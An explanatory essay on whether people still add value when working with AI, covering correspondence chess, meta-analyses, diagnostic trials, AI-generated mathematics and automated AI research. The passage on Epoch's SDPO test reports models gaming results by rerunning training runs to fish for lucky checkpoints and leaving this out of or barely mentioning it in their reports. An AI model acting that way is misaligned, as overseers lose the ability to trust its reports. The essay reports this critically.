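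Time limits mattered because people need time to help. The economist Tyler Cowen had presented freestyle chess as a model for future work in his book *Average Is Over*, and he reconsidered that case in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (November 2013). He thought people had long since stopped adding anything in games of 30 or 60 seconds. In 90-minute games, the best teams had beaten engines around 2008, but he wrote that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". Some commentators thought people still helped when players had a day per move. People therefore stopped being useful first in the fastest games, where waiting for them did the most harm, as Mowshowitz's argument about speed would predict.

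Software then took over the job of choosing between engines. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* in 2024 that engines had for years been too strong for a person to gain anything by doing this. New kinds of engine later made the choice worthwhile again, but now a program made it. Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten AI systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that when one approach got stuck, the program turned to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

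Humans stayed useful longest at directing the search. In his 2023 magazine article, Edwards insisted that "there's still a role for humanity here". His other article that year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), was less hopeful. He wrote that engines based on neural networks had changed everything, and that the main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. When he tried this against Sergey Osipov in the world final, he needed 37 moves to induce one pawn advance. He calculated that the next would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would let Osipov claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

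The magazine article also contains evidence that hardware now matters a great deal. Edwards ran two servers that evaluated nearly 100 million positions a second. He attributed the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. If experienced players fall to the bottom of the table for lack of hardware, their skill at directing engines can't make up for a large hardware disadvantage.

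### When almost every game is a draw

The last three correspondence world championship finals have produced very few wins, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics* and Gian-Maria Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025, 2026).

| Final | Started | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 | 119 of 136 games | 17, of which 13 were against the same player |
| 33rd | November 2022 | 126 of 136 games | 10, all because a player died |
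| 34th | December 2024 | Every game finished by August 2026 (54% of the total) | None so far |

Edwards won the 32nd final on a tiebreak with two wins, one of them from an opponent's clerical error, and 14 draws. Ten people share the 33rd title. They drew every game except the one against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. *Correspondence Chess* (ChessBase, 2015) already treated a draw rate of 80 to 90% as a crisis. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) put the rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

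Draws become more common as play improves because a player can normally win only if the opponent makes a mistake. This limits how much anyone's help can improve a team's results. Suppose a person's help lets a team win 1.5 of every 100 games against an equally strong engine and lose 0.5, instead of winning one and losing one. The team's score rises from 50 points to 50.5. Reliably distinguishing that gain from luck would take about 800 games, but each player in a full world final plays 16.

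The results of correspondence finals also can't show how an engine would do alone, because every entrant is a person with engines. Edwards scorns people who think they could draw with top correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges them to prove it. That experiment would be useful, particularly with the same hardware on both sides. But if it took hundreds of games to detect the person's contribution, that contribution would matter very little to someone who cares only about results.

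Organisers are looking for ways to reveal differences in skill again. Nickel helped arrange a tournament, which began in November 2025, to test a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win earns five points, and a draw gives three points to the side with more material left and one to the other. Another trial makes players start from unbalanced openings, as engine championships do. In *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), a forum discussion, one entrant looked forward to an event where 99% of games would not be draws. Either format could reveal small differences, but only games against unassisted engines would show whether people still add anything.

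Many people still enjoy correspondence chess. Entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026, although the organisers had trouble finding 17 qualified players who wanted to play in the final.

### Can a weaker partner still help?

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the question using simulated teams. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. Maia played at the level of a strong amateur. If both programs chose the same move, the team played it; otherwise a third program, the "manager", picked one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

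In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or team | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on the partners' results | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

Choosing well between two mediocre players was clearly valuable, but being good at chess was not the best qualification for it. The engine that served as manager would have scored 0.94 at its strongest setting if it had played the games itself. It probably chose poorly because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when the weaker partners had to suggest the moves that followed. The trained manager was not given the suggested moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to choose in which positions.

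The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Both realistic managers still made the team better than Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still improved the team considerably by using Maia's moves sparingly, but it chose them by simulating how the game would go against that exact opponent, which nobody can do in a real game. Some of Maia's moves were still worth using, but they had become too rare for the realistic managers to pick out.

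In the early 1980s, Kopec and Bratko found that computers were better at tactics and people were better at long-term positional play, especially with pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in the trained manager's choices and found no single feature that explained them. So a person would have no reliable rule of thumb for when to overrule a modern engine.

The study may underestimate real teams, because it involved no people, and a real player can investigate a disagreement, as Edwards did, instead of just picking a side. On the other hand, Leela played without looking ahead, so even its strongest version was far weaker than a tournament engine. A useful further test would replace Maia with a second engine, because an oracle would benefit from almost any second opinion, and Zahavy's results suggest that another machine could provide one.

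### Does chess predict anything else?

In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, called it irresponsible of Cowen and Kasparov to reassure people with the example of freestyle chess, since engines were obviously going to keep improving. Gwern estimated that human-computer teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

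A reader objected that games with limited options and full information tell us little about the full range of human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have written books generalising from such games back when they liked doing so. Kasparov had already made much the same point as the reader in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, where he told Cowen that any game covers only "a very limited area of human intelligence".

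Gwern's reply is fair to the two authors, but it shows only that nobody should cite chess selectively, and both sides could meet that standard by dropping the example. Whether chess predicts what will happen in other work depends on why people stopped improving on the engine's play. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so nobody has to decide what counts as winning, and an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. Most jobs don't let an AI learn so easily. A chess player also has no information about the position that the engine lacks, while a doctor may have learned something from talking to the patient that isn't in the AI's data.

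Chess therefore excludes two of the main reasons to expect people to stay useful, which are that they have private knowledge and that they set goals. People can help a chess computer only by judging the same information differently and sometimes better. The history of chess is good evidence that this advantage can run out within a couple of decades, but much weaker evidence about work in which people know things that AI doesn't.

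Other fields could also change faster than chess did. Gwern argues that the era of teams would have been even shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. Companies have much stronger reasons to automate law or programming than anyone had to improve a chess engine. Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under pressure by 2033 because they have similar tools. His argument is plausible but leaves out the differences described above.

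The cyborg period lasted longer when players had more time. At ordinary tournament speeds, it lasted 10 to 16 years, starting around 1998, if the León events count as the start, and ending between 2008, when teams were still winning, and about 2014. In correspondence chess, it lasted roughly 20 to 25 years. In 2017, Edwards was still finding winning ideas that engines rejected, but by 2023 he thought such chances had nearly disappeared. Both end dates are uncertain because the PAL tournaments stopped before an engine had won one alone, and correspondence finals have no unassisted engines for comparison. If teams still outscored engines on equal hardware from unbalanced openings, the cyborg period in slow chess would not be over.

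## Do people working with AI now do better than AI alone?

In correspondence chess, no engines play without human help, so the teams can't be compared with AI alone, but a minority of experiments on other kinds of work do test the AI alone. On average, people working with AI do better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The results vary a lot between tasks, and in most of the experiments people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

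### What the averages show

To pool experiments that measure different things, such as diagnostic accuracy and advertisement quality, researchers need a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. If students with a tutor average 75 and students without one average 70, g is 0.5, which statisticians conventionally call a medium effect. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average tutored student beats about 69% of the untutored students.

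As of October 2026, AutoAnalysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues, had pooled 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents find the papers and extract the figures, so the analysis can grow as new experiments appear. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, or 5.3 points on the scale of the exam, but they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35, or 3.5 points.

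The loss is based on much less evidence than the gain, only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Eight of those experiments had unusual results. Without them the loss shrinks to 0.20, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because it measures them against whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, and when the two are close, the higher scorer probably had some luck.

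*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

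One research group got both results using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, tasks where people add to the AI's accuracy, like identifying birds, will gradually become tasks where they reduce it, like spotting fake hotel reviews.

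People who outperform an AI don't always gain from its help, though. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial on interpreting electrical tests of muscles and nerves, the AI's own reports scored 0.70 for quality, while doctors scored 0.94 with or without its help.

### How a team falls below its own AI

A team can score lower than its AI only if the person rejects some answers that were right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the person overrides it in 12, including 8 where it was right. Even if the person corrects the other 4, the team scores 90 − 8 + 4 = 86.

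A third of the answers this person rejected were wrong, compared with a tenth of the AI's answers overall, so they are more than three times as good as chance at finding its mistakes. But an override raises the score on average only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI in that particular case, which is hard to achieve against a strong AI. The same is true for anyone who reviews AI-written code.

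The same skill at checking answers can improve a weak AI's results but worsen a strong AI's. The person in the example catches 40% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects about 9% of its correct answers. If those rates stay the same as the AI improves, the results per 100 cases are roughly as follows.

| AI alone | Correct answers the person rejects | Mistakes the person corrects | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
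| 70 | 6 | 12 | 76 |
| 90 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| 98 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

The person stops helping once the AI is right in about 82 cases out of 100. Yet the team's score rises in every row, so an employer who measured only the team would think the partnership was going well. In practice, the two rates would change. A better AI's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would make the person less useful, but people may also override an AI less often once they trust it.

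### Doctors who don't take good advice

Some of the best recent experiments that also test the AI alone are in medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, up to ten complex cases. Each doctor listed up to three possible diagnoses. One group then saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and could revise their lists.

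Doctors included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time, so on these cases, using AI alone would have produced more correct diagnoses than having doctors work with it.

The teams in the trial lost accuracy mainly when doctors didn't take correct advice from GPT-5. In 178 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 suggested the right one, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. Incorrect suggestions did almost no damage, turning only one of 69 correct answers into a wrong one.

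Other trials show a similar gap, though its size varies. Bentegeac and colleagues cite *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. Doctors in that trial scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of GPT-4, doctors scored 74% without the model and 76% with it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trials used different cases, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. But scores in Everett's trial differed between the two ways of working with AI, which suggests that better procedures could close part of the gap.

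People often seem slow to accept correct advice from AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong initial diagnoses after consulting the AI. Expertise may make the problem worse. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested heart specialists on diagnosing a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases in a set chosen for the study. The AI identified all of them, but the specialists changed their diagnoses little with its help, and the most experienced specialists changed theirs least.

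These experiments probably overstate how well AI does alone, because by the time it receives a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which details to include. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how much this kind of input matters by giving models misleading notes from a clinician. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when it answered without reasoning through the case, while models that reasoned at greater length lost 1.7 to 4.4 points. The person who supplies the information can therefore make the AI's answers better or worse, but stronger models seem harder to mislead.

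### What the mammography trial did and did not test

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, was much larger, with about 106,000 women, and took place in an ordinary screening programme. In one group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist then read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings when making their decisions. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

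Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the two radiologists, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could be chance. AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

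This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists and can replace much of their work. It doesn't show whether the radiologists helped the AI, because no group had the AI read the scans alone. The radiologists may have caught cancers that it missed or dismissed some that it found, so the trial doesn't show whether the partnership will stay useful for long.

The closest evidence on AI working alone comes from old scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers, including some that appeared only in later years, while the first radiologist to read each scan found 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. These results don't show how the AI compares with a radiologist who uses AI. When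 the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold for raising an alarm. Noticing and fixing such a problem is useful human work, but it takes far fewer people than reading every scan.

Other trials in ordinary clinics also lacked an AI-alone group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, for example, followed more than 9,000 patients in Kenya and found no significant difference in treatment failures between clinicians with AI and those without. Researchers have good reasons not to leave patients to an unsupervised program, but that makes real clinics the hardest place to test whether clinicians with AI do better than AI alone.

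### When a weaker partner still adds information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates how much separate evidence can add, using a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Suppose an AI flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, it flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If an equally accurate doctor with separate evidence flags the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%.

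Even a much weaker doctor, who flags only half of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, would raise the chance that a flagged patient is ill from 6.5% to about 41%. These gains depend on the doctor's mistakes being unrelated to the AI's. If the same shadow on a scan misleads both, the second opinion adds almost nothing.

The paper turns this into a model of when the AI should work alone. Its central quantity is the overlap, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who perfectly combined their own evidence with the AI's would never make the result worse, however good the AI became. But people often count shared evidence twice, a habit researchers call correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who has noticed a shadow on an X-ray may treat the AI's warning about the same shadow as independent confirmation.

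The model measures evidence by its precision, which is higher the less uncertainty it leaves. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's evidence and τA that of the AI's. The average squared error of the AI alone is 1/(τ₀ + τA). For a person who uses the AI but counts shared evidence twice, it is

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term is the error if the two sources had nothing in common. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. The AI should work alone once its own error is the smaller of the two. If τ₀ and τH are both 1, as in the paper's illustrations, the formula gives these break-even points:

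| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | The AI does better alone once its evidence is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 times as precise as the person's |
| 20% | 3.1 times as precise |
| 45% | 1.5 times as precise |
| 67% | 1.1 times as precise |

When the overlap is more than 75%, the team is never the best choice, and the AI should take over as soon as it outperforms the person. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern helps explain why cyborg periods could differ so much in length. The overlap is close to total in chess but may be much lower in family medicine.

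The model assumes that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same kinds of data. That could change if AI began to listen to consultations or observe patients directly, since it would gain evidence that only the doctor used to have. People can delay the break-even point by learning to separate what the AI adds from what they already know. If they don't, the model implies that sufficiently good AI always does better alone. The model also leaves out wages and delays, which would bring an employer to the break-even point sooner.

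### What the experiments may miss

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the person could reject good answers. If the partners divide the task instead, the person can't make the AI's parts worse. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better relative to the best single partner than teams that didn't. This is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as an idea for new experiments. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

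Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed dividing chest X-rays between AI and doctors in this way. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports his team's finding that AI advice did not improve 227 radiologists' results on average, mainly because they gave it too little weight. Under his proposal, the AI would read the cases it is confident about and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This should produce better results than giving doctors advice on every case, but their share of the work would shrink as the AI became confident about more cases.

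Another option is to pool separate opinions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* did this for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and language models made more accurate diagnoses than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. The comparison with groups of models matters most, because it suggests that doctors contributed something that additional models did not. The study dates from June 2025, so someone should repeat it with current models.

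Most experiments are also too short for people to learn much. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. People are unlikely to learn when to trust an unfamiliar AI under those conditions.

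Only ten of the papers included feedback on results. Teams with feedback scored 0.12 above the better partner on average and teams without it scored 0.17 below, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, teams with feedback were 0.30 ahead and teams without it were 0.31 behind. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can find out that it was wrong. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

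Learning can bring a human-AI team up to the level of the AI alone without making the person useful. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to go along with a better AI when they had informative signals about its performance. To do better than the AI alone, people have to learn which of its answers to reject. That is harder in jobs where errors take a long time to discover, as when a missed cancer is found two years later.

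AI is also less dependable than its best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, in sets of four versions of the same problem. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But they would answer all four versions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row, for an estimated 85.8% of the sets on average. Where one failure in a long run would do serious damage, a person who catches occasional mistakes could be well worth including.

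Individual participants answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed any that fewer than three of four people solved. The best models therefore beat the average person on this exam. But people and models make different mistakes, and this sort of difference allows a weaker partner to help. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

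Some of the inconsistency can be fixed more cheaply than by adding a person. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would fix part of that. Models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the 16-answer test on 83.4% of the sets, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed on 92.4%.

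Mistakes that a model makes every time are harder to remove. A second model may not catch them, because different companies' models tend to fail on the same questions. In one set of spatial puzzles with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. A person is most likely to improve on AI in cases like this, provided someone can identify those cases in advance.

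## How much of the work of research do people still do?

In most of the experiments above, whoever set the task already knew the answer, but in real research somebody first has to choose a question whose answer isn't known. The work can be divided into five steps: choosing a question, finding an approach, carrying it out, checking the result and judging how much it matters. On many problems in mathematics, AI now does the middle three with almost no help. In open-ended AI research, it carries out the work well but often chooses a poor approach. In laboratories, people still do much of the physical work.

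### Mathematics and computer science

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

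*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. The success rate is low, but a failed attempt costs little. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If every attempt cost $1,000, whether or not it succeeded, each full solution cost about $17,000. At least one major result needed more than the standard procedure.

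People had chosen the questions, often decades earlier, and the model found the approaches, some of which experts had not laid out in advance. In 2007, the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently perform any operation, given the right table of yes-or-no answers to consult. The model proved that it could. Aaronson recalls in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that most experts had expected the opposite.

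Software did much of the checking. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so a person still has to compare the two. The comparison can be a small job. One paper takes 199 pages to prove that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

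People did much more of this work at the start of the year. In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had assembled to test AI. OpenAI (2026) relied on outside experts to judge the answers, and thought at least five were probably correct. It had also thought its answer to the second problem was correct, but changed its mind after seeing other people's analysis. Later, an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten more problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people turned the model's arguments into papers with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. By October, OpenAI was releasing hundreds of AI-generated papers.

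People were still trying to understand the released proofs, which included one of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", and she asked GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of its main claims from pieces scattered through the text. Aaronson thought that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. He expects mathematicians who understand them to find new uses for the ideas, but admits that people could also leave it to AI to understand them.

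AI has begun to help judge which problems are important. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, from a list that AI ranked.

Anthropic has described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem about the zeta function. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new result related to it. According to Anthropic, Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

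Claude then had its copies review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that the finding was new, and recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked it. Sumner did contribute, since Claude's first attempt had failed, but a short program could send the same messages. Choosing the hypothesis and confirming the result are better examples of work that people still did.

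People and AI divided the steps differently in the other well-known results of autumn 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) concerns a basic logic problem that researchers had long believed to need exponential time, meaning the work multiplies each time the problem grows. People had posed the problem decades earlier, but an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

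In two other projects, AI took proofs that people had already found and put them into a form that a computer could check. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People still set the direction in both projects, but very few people could direct a large amount of work.

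People contributed more to the records for elliptic curves, equations whose "rank" measures how rich their supply of fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. AI helped to carry out the searches, but the technique came from the mathematician Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

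### AI research

Research on AI matters more than its size suggests, because AI that could do it alone might quickly close its remaining gaps in other fields. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

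By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the rules. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which would eventually give even a useless method a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote while working that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left out its own. People therefore had to check every result, which used up some of the time the models might have saved.

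Models had trouble matching the SDPO paper's result even when they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still could not match the published result.

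The comparison is hard on AI in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training method fail and are never published. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. To find out how much better people are, Epoch would have to give several researchers the same task and resources, preferably some with AI and some without.

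In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that had no single score, each the central question of an unpublished paper. They asked the papers' original authors to grade the answers as they would grade a submission to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data going into a model for tables. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments.

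The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

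The agents' first ideas were good too. Both original authors noticed that the hypotheses resembled their own early ones. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial data sets, got poor results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

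More surprisingly, the agents had received much of the right criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had given them an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It objected that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that better ones were impossible, which was essentially Nguyen's complaint. Over about 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with better experiments.

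This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own methods. The team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had publicly predicted that AI would change the world slowly. But the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They published the reviews and much of the agents' work, so outsiders can judge the papers.

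Other evidence shows AI research speeding up, even though AI can't do it alone. In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated progress at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

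Licklider's arithmetic puts a rough limit on the human share of the work. If people's steps still take as long as before, a doubling in speed means those steps took up no more than half of the original time. If the speed doubled again while people worked as before, they could have taken up no more than a quarter. The calculation ignores the staff and computing that a company can add, but it suggests a way to test whether some human steps are indispensable. If they are, the acceleration should level off.

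Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the acceleration might not level off soon (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She calculates that if it compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. The METR findings are consistent with the rejected papers, because an agent that does all the engineering but chooses poor experiments can greatly speed up a researcher who chooses good ones.

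Routine work at a research organisation seems to be at a similar stage. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. In an earlier, smaller test, one researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

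### Laboratories

In a laboratory, somebody or something also has to handle the materials, and sometimes people do this while AI does the thinking. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) described a system of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. The agents proposed a way to treat the disease, selected drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested the next experiment. The most promising drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. This nearly reverses Licklider's division of labour, since the computer formed the hypotheses and people carried out the tests.

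Robots can also do some of the physical lab work. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, and the cost of making a test protein fell by 40%. People chose the goal, and they still handled chemicals and helped improve the procedures.

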